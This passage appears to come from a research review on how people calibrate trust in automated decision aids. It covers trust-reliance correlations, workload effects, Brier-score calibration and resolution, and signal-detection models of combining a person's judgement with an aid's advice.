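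The first experiment couldn't show how often people relied on the aid, because participants saw its answer before giving their own. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, fixed this by asking people to answer both before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. They recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80, leaving out those whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time. They measured reliance, which they call dependence, as how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own.

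Average trust didn't change significantly with either the improving or the worsening aid. Final accuracy closely followed the aid's reliability. Switching also changed in the expected direction, but only slightly, rising by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and falling by about 3 with the worsening one. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

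It may seem odd that accuracy could follow the aid so closely when trust didn't change and switching hardly did. But some simple algebra shows that this is what one should expect. Let *a* be the share of images a person gets right at first, *r* the aid's reliability, and *s* the share of disagreements in which she switches to the aid's answer. Suppose that her errors are unrelated to the aid's, and that she switches as readily when the aid is wrong as when it is right. With only two possible answers, her final accuracy is then

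*a* + *s*(*r* − *a*).

Suppose a user gets 65% right at first and switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, whatever the aid's reliability. Her final accuracy is 57.5% with the useless aid and 82.5% with the perfect one, a rise of 25 points without any calibration. If her switching rose from 45% to 55% over the six blocks, as it might roughly have in the group with the improving aid, her accuracy would rise by 26 points, nearly all of it because the aid got better.

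The same formula shows that better calibration could have helped in this design, because the aid's accuracy varied widely. This person would do best by ignoring the aid when its accuracy is 50 or 60% and always following it from 70% upwards. She would then average 78.3%, compared with 70% for switching half of the time and 75% for always following. To benefit, people would also have needed a good idea of their own accuracy.

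Holland and colleagues suspected that their participants lacked the feedback to judge how well they were doing. So in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 people the correct answer after every image. They expected trust to follow reliability now that people could see each of the aid's mistakes, but it didn't. People who started with the perfect aid trusted their aid more throughout than people who started with the useless one, even after the two aids had in effect swapped reliability.

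Accuracy again followed the aid's reliability, more strongly in the group that started with the perfect aid. In the formula, accuracy follows reliability more steeply when *s* is larger, so this pattern would appear if the more trusting group switched more often. Holland and Neyedli likewise suggest that the other group may have relied on the aid less. Trust may therefore have somewhat influenced how much people relied on the aid in general, even though trust didn't change when the aid did.

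These experiments measured trust and accuracy and compared group averages. Unlike the study by Merritt and colleagues, they didn't test whether the individuals with the best-calibrated trust were the most accurate. They do show that performance can change greatly without a matching change in trust.

### Who keeps track of a changing aid?

Some people's trust does respond to changes in an aid, and researchers have looked for what sets them apart. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, participants did the baggage task with an aid whose reliability varied, and the researchers measured how far each person expected automation to be trustworthy. People with high expectations were more sensitive to changes in the aid, whether it became more or less reliable.

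The difference disappeared when the researchers changed what people believed caused the aid's errors. They concluded that blaming errors on something outside the aid helps people understand when its reliability will differ. For example, a screener who thinks the aid fails on blurry images has a reason to expect it to do better on sharp ones.

However, the study's findings concern trust and perceived reliability, and give no evidence that the more sensitive participants found more weapons or caught more of the aid's errors. The researchers claim only that changing how people explain errors may lead to more appropriate trust.

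Holland and colleagues recount that in the first Dalhousie experiment, trust changed more with the aid's reliability among participants who were more confident in their own ability. Perhaps people who are sure of their answers treat a disagreement as evidence about the aid, while people who are unsure can't tell who made the mistake. But a confident person who is often wrong would misjudge the aid in many disagreements, so confidence alone wouldn't guarantee good calibration.

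### No replication so far

No one seems to have published a replication of Merritt and colleagues' test in 2025 or 2026, although some recent work is similar. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people worked with an AI system that stated its confidence in each answer. Some versions distorted the stated confidence or even inverted it, so that the system was right more often when its stated confidence was lower.

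The researchers grouped the trials by the AI's stated confidence. Within each group, they compared how often the AI was right with how often people believed it was right. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more trials. If the AI was right on 90% of its high-confidence answers and people believed 70% of those answers, the gap for that group was 20 points. This kind of calibration is more specific than an overall estimate of reliability because it depends on the AI's stated confidence, which varies from case to case.

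Over the session, people became both better calibrated and more accurate on average, even when the AI's confidence was misleading. But practice alone can improve both averages, so this doesn't show that the people who became best calibrated were also the most accurate.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines an earlier step, how well people estimate an aid's reliability, and how this varies with their experience of the aid and how noticeable its errors are.

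Researchers who want to repeat the original test can get some of the materials from *DATASET*, a set of 150 X-ray images of luggage for screening experiments, hosted by Merritt's university. Using its difficulty ratings, which are based on the answers of 990 adults, an experimenter could decide in advance whether the aid fails on bags that most people would judge correctly alone or on bags that most would get wrong.

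## Why do trust ratings and actual reliance differ?

Calibrated trust can improve performance only if trust affects what people do. If two screeners use the same aid, the one who trusts it more should rely on it more. Researchers can test this by asking people how much they trust an aid and then counting how often they use it or agree with it.

### How closely trust and reliance are related

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected correlations between trust ratings and reliance from human factors studies. The studies could use any trust questionnaire but had to measure reliance directly, such as by counting how often people turned the automation on or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust explained about 2% of the variance in reliance. At that correlation, the more trusting of two users would rely on the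 aid more about 55% of the time.

The average correlation is rough. Patton gives it as 0.13 in her discussion, but the 25 correlations in her table average 0.15, or about 0.16 when weighted by sample size. They come from only ten papers and range from −0.23 to 0.71. The 0.71 comes from a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray with six operators. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97, and their other experiment that year found −0.16. In the largest sample, of 360 people, the correlation was 0.30 with a less automated aid and 0.09 with a more automated one. At least one paper reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one, which would make the average slightly too high.

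Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation between trust and reliance across people. They separately examined experiments that varied the aid's reliability. They found that raising reliability increased trust about twice as much as it increased reliance, according to a Colorado State University master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026).

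A better aid gets more trust and more reliance, but among people using the same aid, those who trust it more hardly rely on it more. Suppose one group of screeners has a 60% accurate aid, gives it an average trust rating of 4 out of 7 and follows it in 60% of disagreements. Another group has a 90% accurate aid, rates it 5 and follows it in 80% of disagreements. Trust and reliance are both higher in the second group, but if they are unrelated within each group, a supervisor whose screeners all use the same aid can't predict from their trust ratings who will follow it more often.

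People may use rating scales differently. A cautious person's 5 may express as much trust as an enthusiastic person's 7, which would weaken the correlation between trust ratings and reliance across people, even if each person relied on an aid more whenever she trusted it more. Testing this requires several ratings from the same person, which some recent studies have collected.

### Confidence in one's own ability

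In Patton's first experiment, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task, and could choose whether to use automation. They used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

Two screeners who trust an aid equally may therefore behave in opposite ways if one is confident in her own ability and the other isn't. This may be why Patton's table includes three slightly negative correlations between trust and use from a 1992 study of 18 participants by Lee and Moray. They concluded that self-confidence was an important part of the decision to use automation.

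People can also misjudge their own ability. Patton cites a 1995 study by Riley in which people's confidence in themselves affected how much they used automation, but their accuracy without it did not. People tend to be overconfident on difficult tasks, where they are most likely to need help. A screener may therefore know exactly how accurate her aid is and still ignore it because she overestimates her own accuracy.

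### Workload and prompts

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators in a simulator. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, handling four subtasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring a system and answering communications. They could hand any subtask to automation that was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% reliable in others. If their performance dropped too low, a prompt suggested turning the automation on.

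Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in Jian's trust scale. Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted or whether they accepted a prompt. The aviators also did not use the 90% reliable automation significantly more than the 70% version. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both versions may have seemed good enough to people with four tasks to do.

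Workload did predict whether aviators accepted prompts. Their average workload rating was about 21 when they accepted one and 16 when they didn't. Reliance also varied by subtask. Without a prompt, aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so automating them may have brought more relief.

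With only 17 people, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a correlation as small as Patton's average. The trust scale also measured trust in the automation as a whole, which can't explain why the same aviator automated tracking and answered the radio herself. The study provides stronger evidence that workload and the type of task affect reliance than that trust has no effect.

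Other evidence on workload is mixed. Of the three experiments Patton could use on this question, one found that a heavier load changed neither trust nor reliance. Another found that under a heavier load people trusted the aid more and accepted its alarms more often, but accepted its silences less often. Short cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted reliance better when workload was low. This seems plausible, since an overloaded person may have to accept the aid's help whether or not she trusts it.

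The prompts in the Army study are also a mild form of instruction. An aviator may accept one because the system suggests it, whatever she thinks of the system's quality. Aviators tended to leave automation on longer when they had turned it on themselves than when they had accepted it after a prompt. A workplace rule could weaken the link between trust and reliance even more. If a supervisor requires screeners to open every bag the aid marks, they will all follow its alarms equally, so their trust in the alarms won't predict how often they follow them.

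### The cost of checking and the cost of a mistake

Suppose a clerk believes an aid misreads one invoice in ten. If she checks its work, she catches half the misreadings. She later loses five minutes for each one she misses. Checking an invoice therefore saves her 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 15 seconds on average. It's worth doing if it takes ten seconds but not if it takes twenty, even though her opinion of the aid is the same in both cases.

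Effort seems to matter in experiments too. In a 1995 study that Patton describes, Harris and colleagues trained people for seven hours before letting them choose between levels of automation. They changed levels more often than people new to the task, which Patton attributes partly to switching taking them less mental effort. Training may also have taught them when switching was useful, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

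Making mistakes more time-consuming has a similar effect to making checks quicker. If the clerk lost an hour to a missed misreading instead of five minutes, checking would save her three minutes per invoice on average, so even a two-minute check would be worthwhile. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, a review of the limited research on this subject, reports that people's reliance depends on both whether risk is present and how risky they think the situation is.

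Risk may also change trust itself, since trust, as Lee and See define it, requires that a person has something to lose. But the clerk's estimate that the aid misreads one invoice in ten needn't change. A researcher who measured how reliable she thinks the aid is would find her estimate calibrated both before and after she started checking every invoice.

Incentives can also make reliance differ from trust. If an employer fines screeners for missed weapons but ignores delays, the screeners have a reason to open every bag the system marks, even when they know most alarms are false.

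### Distrusting an aid and following it, trusting it and checking

These other causes of reliance explain why people sometimes follow an aid they don't trust, which can look irrational. A novice might do so if even a poor aid is right more often than she is, and an overloaded operator may have no time to do the task herself. Patton expects that depending on a distrusted system causes stress and extra checking, which could harm the operator's other work. If so, trust could affect performance even when it doesn't change how often people follow the aid.

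Conversely, people can trust an aid and still check it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced British rail signallers using a system that automatically sets routes for trains. Signallers can step in when they disagree with it, but it doesn't show which route it will set next. The researchers recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, then gave him a trust questionnaire.

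Among the 19 signallers in the analysis, those who stepped in least were more likely to agree that they trusted the system, but trust did not differ between those who monitored it most and least. The signallers spent about half their time on monitoring alone, and none left his workstation for more than three minutes. A signaller who trusts the system still has to know where the trains are in case he needs to act, and looking at a screen takes little effort.

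Balfe and colleagues compared groups of only five to eight people, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in monitoring. Their positive results are also less certain than they look, because they compared answers to 19 statements across three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. Nine reached significance, and about three would be expected to do so by chance.

Trusting an aid may even lead people to check it more. In a 2012 study by Pak and colleagues, which Patton includes, 45 participants could reveal extra information before deciding whether to accept an aid's advice. Those who trusted the aid more looked at the information more often, with a correlation of 0.35. They may have trusted the aid more because they had seen that the information supported its advice.

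### Asking about trust at the moment of decision

Many of the weak correlations come from questionnaires that measure trust in an aid in general, while reliance is a decision about a particular case. Trust ratings might predict behaviour much better if researchers asked people about that case just before they decided.

Short's two experiments, with 208 and 163 students, allow a partial test. Participants decided whether a school should close because of snow, and closing was the right decision if at least six inches fell. On each trial they saw a forecast from an imaginary weather service, rated how much they trusted it on a six-point scale, made their decision and then learned how much snow fell. The services led to the right decision 70% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. Everyone had one block of ten trials with only the forecast and another that added raw data, such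 as temperature and humidity.

In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. Showing people the data raised their trust before the decision by about 0.4 points and made them less accurate, but didn't change how often they followed the forecast.

In the second experiment, the raw data matched the actual snowfall, so a careful reader could use it to spot a bad forecast. Trust before the decision rose by about 0.6 points, while reliance fell. Short suggests that participants may have trusted the data more and the forecast less. That would explain both results, but it would also mean that the trust rating partly measured trust in the data rather than in the advice. Reliance didn't differ significantly when Short compared the two experiments directly, so it is less certain that reliance fell than that it failed to rise with trust.

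Reliance also varied much more than trust with a forecast's distance from six inches, the threshold for closing the school. A forecast of nine inches, for example, leaves plenty of room for error. For each inch further from the threshold, the odds that people followed the forecast grew by a factor of about 2.5 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second. At the lower rate, someone who follows three out of four forecasts at one distance would follow about seven out of eight at one inch further. Trust rose by only about a tenth of a point per inch. Distance from the threshold explained 31% and 42% of the variation in reliance in the two experiments, but only 1% and 2% of the variation in trust.

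Trust in a specific case therefore moved in the right direction, but far too little to explain the change in behaviour. The wording of the question may partly explain this. Participants rated their trust in "Tuesday's forecast", and a person can reasonably trust a forecast of six inches to within an inch while doubting that the school needs to close.

Short doesn't report how well the rating on each trial predicted the decision on that trial, so the reply could still be partly right. Answers to a more exact question, such as whether the advice to close the school is correct today, would probably predict the decision better. But that question comes close to asking people what they are about to do, which is an intention in Lee and See's model, and the aim was to find out whether the attitude of trust leads to that intention.

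### When people follow advice more but gain little

Even if trust did increase reliance, performance might not improve as much. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people in two online experiments predicted whether couples who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first gave a probability for each couple unaided, then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their answers. Some also learned the true outcome after each revised answer, and some saw explanations of the AI's predictions.

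What Ahn and colleagues call trust is a measure of reliance, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A person who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and moves to 60% has gone halfway and scores 0.5. Moving to 90% would score 1.25, which the researchers call overshooting. Moving to 30% would score −0.25, which they call contradicting the AI.

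Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced people's errors by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the improvement wasn't significant. Explanations had no reliable effect on either measure.

The average weight of advice doesn't show how people responded to the feedback. The share of answers that overshot the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that contradicted the AI from 3% to 7%. People were particularly likely to contradict the AI if they had followed it on an earlier couple and then found that their own first answer was better. Ahn and colleagues think these extreme responses explain why performance improved so little.

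Contradicting a good adviser clearly reduces accuracy, but overshooting the advice is harder to judge because the experimenters paid people by one rule and scored them by another. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date. Payment depended on the squared error, so answering 70% would earn more on average than answering 100%. The main performance score used the absolute error, which averages 0.42 for an answer of 70% but only 0.30 for an answer of 100%. A person who overshot towards certainty could therefore earn less on average and still get a better score. This may be why overshooting reduced the benefit of the AI's advice only when people moved at least twice the distance to the AI's answer.

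### How weak links multiply

A modest improvement in performance is also what one should expect when several imperfect links connect calibration to results. Suppose calibration has a correlation of 0.4 with appropriate reliance, and appropriate reliance has a correlation of 0.5 with performance. These would be respectable figures in psychology. A person whose calibration is one standard deviation above average should then be 0.4 standard deviations above average in appropriate reliance. Half of that advantage carries over to performance:

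0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The square of 0.20 is 0.04, so calibration would explain 4% of the variance in performance. This assumes that the relationships are linear and that calibration affects performance only through appropriate reliance. If calibration also helped in another way, such as by reducing stress, and this added 0.10, the total correlation would be 0.30 and calibration would explain 9% of the variance. A path that hurt performance would lower the total correlation.

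Two moderately strong links, one from calibration to appropriate reliance and one from appropriate reliance to performance, could easily produce the 9% and 4% that Merritt and colleagues found. Those figures look disappointing if one expects calibration to be the main cause of good performance. But for calibration to correlate at 0.5 with performance through appropriate reliance alone, the two links would have to average about 0.7.

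The same reasoning applies to the speed-dating experiments. If every standard deviation of extra reliance improves performance by half a standard deviation, raising reliance by 0.3 standard deviations should improve performance by 0.15. Performance improved by almost exactly that much in the first experiment, but by less in the second.

Measurement error shrinks the correlation further. The correction for noisy scores, run in reverse, turns a true correlation *r* into the one a researcher should expect to observe, given measurement reliabilities of *m*₁ and *m*₂:

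*r* × √(*m*₁ × *m*₂).

Suppose the true correlation between calibration and performance is 0.20, and the measurement reliabilities are 0.8 for the calibration score and 0.5 for the performance score. The expected observed correlation is then 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.13, and the share of variance explained falls from 4% to 1.6%.

Measurement error isn't enough to explain the weak correlation between trust and reliance, though. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, Patton's average correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.19. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the reliabilities would have to average about 0.3, which is implausibly low.

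## Can a well-calibrated user still miss the aid's errors?

A user whose trust matches her aid's reliability, and who relies on the aid exactly as much as she trusts it, could still miss all its errors, because she can't tell from its overall reliability which recommendations are wrong.

Suppose three people each judge the same 200 yes-or-no cases with an aid that is right in 180 of them. User A knows that the aid is 90% reliable and always follows it. User B also knows this and tries to match reliance to reliability by following the aid in a random 90% of cases and reversing its answer in the rest. User C thinks the aid is only 75% reliable and checks each case herself. She catches 12 of the aid's errors and wrongly overrides 6 of its right answers.

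| | Believed reliability | Advice accepted | Aid errors caught | Right answers overturned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 90% |
| B (on average) | 90% | 180 of 200 | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 82% |
| C | 75% | 182 of 200 | 12 of 20 | 6 of 180 | 93% |

C performs best but would rank last on a score for perceived reliability, with an estimate 15 points off, while A and B would tie for first. A score that compares how often users accept the advice with how often it is right would rank B first, although B performs worst. C accepts almost exactly as much advice as B but does better because the two reject different recommendations.

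B's strategy looks silly, but it resembles something people do. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* describes probability matching, in which a person who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right chooses it 70% of the time instead of always. This costs accuracy when the person has nothing else to go on. A user who follows an aid of reliability *r* in a random share *p* of yes-or-no cases, and reverses it in the rest, is right in this share of them:

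*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

With a 90% aid, each percentage point added to *p* adds 0.8 points to her accuracy, so she should follow it every time.

C's overrides improve her accuracy because she chooses them well. The aid gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so she gains only if she overturns wrong answers at more than nine times the rate she overturns right ones. She overturns 60% of wrong answers and 3.3% of right ones, a ratio of 18. If the aid were right 95% of the time, she would need a ratio above 19, and the same override rates would slightly lower her accuracy.

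Real users can look like A or C. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a simulated face recognition system that was wrong about two of them. The researchers told everyone that the system was 95% accurate, and excluded anyone who later chose 55% when asked how accurate it was. Aided accuracy still ranged from 60% to 100% and averaged 91.3%, below the 95% participants would have scored by always agreeing with the system.

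Thirty-seven participants scored exactly 95%. Eight of them never overruled the system. Another eight corrected both of its errors but overruled two of its right answers, and the remaining 21 must have corrected one error and overruled one right answer.

The study also suggests that trust can help accuracy while hurting error detection. The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points with its help, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who didn't. Working alone, both groups had been right about 78% of the pairs that the system was programmed to get wrong. When they saw the system's wrong answer, the trusting group was right about 53% and the other group about 67%. This difference was only just significant and comes from an exploratory analysis with two system errors per person. Its direction makes sense, though, because people who follow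 an aid more readily also accept more of its errors.

### Calibration and resolution in the Brier score

Weather forecasters have long known a version of this problem. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into parts.

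Suppose that on each case a user states the probability *f* that the aid is right. The outcome *o* is 1 if the aid is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)², so lower is better. Murphy's method groups the cases by stated probability. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ of the *N* cases, all with the stated probability *f*ₖ. The aid is right in a share *o*ₖ of that group and in a share *ō* of all cases. Then

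Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- calibration error = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
- resolution = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*).

Calibration error measures how far the user's stated probabilities are from the aid's actual success rate in the cases given each probability. Forecasters usually call this reliability, which is different from the reliability of the aid. Resolution measures how much the aid's success rate differs between cases the user rates at different probabilities. Uncertainty depends only on how often the aid is right, so the user can't change it.

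User A gives the aid a 0.9 chance of being right in every case. All 200 cases therefore fall into one group, in which the aid is right 90% of the time, so her calibration error is zero. Her resolution is also zero, because the success rate in her only group is the overall success rate. Her Brier score is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. User B has the same beliefs and the same score, and he answers fewer cases correctly only because he acts on those beliefs differently.

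Suppose user C gives a probability of 80% when she accepts the aid's answer and 25% when she rejects it, for an average of 75% across all 200 cases. The aid is right in 174 of the 182 cases she accepts (96%) and 6 of the 18 she rejects (33%). Her calibration error is 0.023 and her resolution is 0.032, so her Brier score is 0.081, which is better than A's.

If C corrected her probabilities to 96% and 33%, her calibration would become perfect and her score would improve to 0.058. But she would still accept and reject the same recommendations, because in a yes-or-no task where both kinds of error are equally bad, her decision depends only on whether she thinks the aid is more likely right than wrong.

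Murphy's resolution differs from Lee and See's, which concerns differences between levels of capability. A user who gives every answer from a 60%-accurate aid a 0.6 chance of being correct, and every answer from a 90%-accurate aid a 0.9 chance, has excellent resolution in Lee and See's sense. She has none in Murphy's sense within either aid's cases, although she would have some if a researcher pooled the two sets. Murphy's term is closer to Lee and See's specificity, applied to individual cases.

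The aid can also supply the information that separates right advice from wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) studied AI systems that state their confidence in each answer. They drew the same distinction between calibration and what they call metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Designers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence values, but improving sensitivity typically requires changing the system itself.

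Li and Steyvers derived a formula for how accurate a person could be with an aid that reports its confidence. Someone with an 80% chance of being right in every case could reach 90% by always following a 90% accurate aid whose confidence is uninformative. She could reach about 92% with an 85% accurate aid if it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one nine times in ten and she knew when to switch to her own judgement. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour of moving dots was most common, and they made better decisions when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

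### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory describes how people use uncertain evidence to decide between two possibilities, such as whether or not a bag contains a weapon. Each X-ray image gives a screener some impression of danger. Bags with weapons give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from bags with and without weapons form overlapping bell curves. The screener's sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion is how strong an impression must be before she says "weapon".

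A hit is a correct "weapon", and researchers calculate sensitivity from the rates of hits and false alarms:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A screener who is right about 80% of both armed and harmless bags has a *d*′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. An aid that is right about 93% of both has a *d*′ of 2.95.

The aid's answer should move the screener's criterion. After an alarm she should say "weapon" on weaker evidence than usual, and after a silence she should demand stronger evidence. Suppose armed and harmless bags are equally common, both kinds of error cost the same, and the aid is equally accurate on both kinds of bag. The best shift away from the neutral point is then

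ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) / *d*′,

where *r* is the aid's reliability and *d*′ is her own sensitivity. Knowing the aid's average reliability is useful here, because it tells her how far to move.

But a user with the best criterion doesn't catch many of the aid's errors. If the 80% screener's errors are independent of the aid's and she knows that the aid is 93% reliable, she should shift her criterion by 1.54. She then scores 93.9% but catches only about 24% of the aid's errors. If she thinks the aid is 85% reliable, she shifts less, scores 93.1% and catches 43%. If she thinks it is 99% reliable, she scores 93.2% and catches 3%. Her accuracy is slightly higher when her belief is correct, but she catches more errors the less reliable she thinks the aid is.

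She could both catch more of the aid's errors and be more accurate if she were better at the task. A screener who is right 90% of the time without the aid, with the same correct belief about the same aid, would score about 96% and catch 61% of the aid's errors. This is one reason to suspect that unaided skill determines how much calibration helps.

The same theory can describe how well people tell right advice from wrong, with right advice replacing the armed bag as the signal. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 0.43. At that sensitivity, a person with no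 bias could correctly classify about 58% of recommendations as right or wrong, compared with 50% by guessing.

### Seven ways to combine two judgements

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's results with seven models of how well a person and an aid should do together. Each model treats the person and the aid as two judges who must agree on one answer.

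In optimal weighting, the aid reports how strong its evidence is, and the person averages this with her own impression, giving more weight to the more sensitive judge. The sensitivity of the team is then

*d*′(team) = √(*d*′(person)² + *d*′(aid)²).

(The archived manuscript omits the squares from this formula, but the reported results fit only the squared version.) Uniform weighting, which counts both judges equally, works almost as well unless one judge is much better than the other.

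The other five models need only a yes or no from the aid. One is the best criterion, which Bartlett and McCarley call the optimal contingent criterion model. In the "best decides" model, the more sensitive judge settles every case, as when user A always follows her aid. In their version of probability matching, the person defers to the aid in a random share of cases equal to its reliability and otherwise gives her own answer. This is better than user B's version, because B reverses the aid without having an opinion of his own. In the "coin flip" model, the person settles each disagreement with the aid at random. In the last model, the team says yes if either judge does.

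The table applies the models to the 93% aid and the 80% person, again assuming independent errors and equal numbers of yes and no cases.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Aid errors caught | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 95.5% | 54% | 1.3% |
| Uniform weighting | 94.9% | 65% | 2.8% |
| Best criterion | 93.9% | 24% | 0.9% |
| Best decides | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability matching | 92% | 6% | 1.4% |
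| Coin flip | 86.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Yes if either says yes | 86.5% | 40% | 10% |

Optimal weighting catches over half of the errors with little loss of accuracy because the aid's evidence is usually weak when it is wrong. Coin flip catches more errors than the best criterion but loses seven points of accuracy because it also overturns a tenth of the aid's many right answers.

The two strategies at the bottom are equally accurate but differ in sensitivity (*d*′). Saying yes if either judge does gives a *d*′ of 2.85, compared with 2.21 for coin flip. Nearly all the errors from saying yes if either judge does are false alarms, and *d*′ measures how well a team separates the two kinds of case regardless of any bias toward saying yes. Bartlett and McCarley compared people with the models by *d*′, so this strategy ranks higher in their results than its accuracy would suggest.

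### What people did with a 93% aid

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments, with 113 people in total, at Flinders University in Australia. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each completed 100 scored trials alone and 100 with an aid, after practising both. The researchers told participants the aid was right 93% of the time, so they didn't have to work out its reliability themselves. After every trial, the researchers also told them whether their own answer was correct.

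If both colours were equally common, people were right about 84 or 85% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by copying its answers. The aid raised sensitivity (*d*′) by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments.

In the combined data, optimal weighting predicted a *d*′ 1.00 higher than people achieved. The predictions were also too high for uniform weighting (by 0.92), best criterion (0.69), saying yes if either judge does (0.46), and best decides (0.29). Probability matching came closest, at 0.11 too high, a difference that could be due to chance. Only coin flip predicted a lower *d*′ than people achieved, by 0.27.

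But people probably weren't matching probabilities, because their answers would then have depended much more on the aid's. Bartlett and McCarley tentatively suggest that people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. On average it shifted by about 0.54 after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other, when the best shift was about 1.19. A model in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements fitted the data equally well, but only if those shares were spread evenly from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that people differ that widely.

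If they are right, the participants' main problem was overturning too many of the aid's right answers, not missing its errors. Someone with a *d*′ of 2, roughly what participants had on their own, would catch about two-thirds of the errors with the observed shifts and overturn 6% of the right answers. With the best shifts, she would catch only about 42% of the errors but overturn 1.4% of the right answers. An aid that is right 93% of the time gives 13 right answers for every wrong one, so the participants' extra suspicion made them lose more right answers than they gained.

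The aid's ratings could have helped with both problems. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave each answer a number showing how strong its evidence was. Given how the researchers programmed it, an answer rated 2 was 99.8% likely to be right, and one rated 0.2 only about 65%. A participant who was right 84% of the time alone could have used her own judgement whenever the rating was below about 0.55 and followed the aid otherwise. She would then have been right about 96% of the time and caught nearly 60% of the aid's errors.

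People did no better with the ratings than in the second experiment, where the aid named only a colour. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the numbers to save effort. But the instructions said only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct. Participants had to work out for themselves how high a rating should be before they relied on the aid, and it made only about seven errors in every 100 trials for them to learn from.

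### Baggage images and graded alarms

People did even worse with images of luggage than with dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images, again with a 93% reliable aid. The three experiments varied when the aid gave its answer, how certain participants could be about the target, and how common knives were. Performance was similar throughout and came closest to the coin flip model, the least efficient one the researchers considered.

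*Leaving money on the table* (2026) examined when people waste most of an aid's help. Its 127 participants did easier or harder versions of a task with aids that varied in reliability. They always fell short of the best possible performance, but the gap was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest version of the task.

The formula for the best shift fits both results. The shift should grow as the aid becomes more reliable and as the person's own *d*′ falls. With a *d*′ of 2, the best shift is 0.42 for a 70% aid and 1.29 for a 93% aid. If the task becomes harder and *d*′ falls to 1, the best shift for the 93% aid doubles to 2.59. Someone who always shifts by about 0.6 would use the 70% aid fairly well but lose much of the benefit of the 93% aid.

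Better calibration might therefore make these people more accurate, if it led them to rely more on good aids. But Bartlett and McCarley's participants already knew how reliable the aid was and still relied on it too little. If they had relied on it more, they would have caught fewer of its errors.

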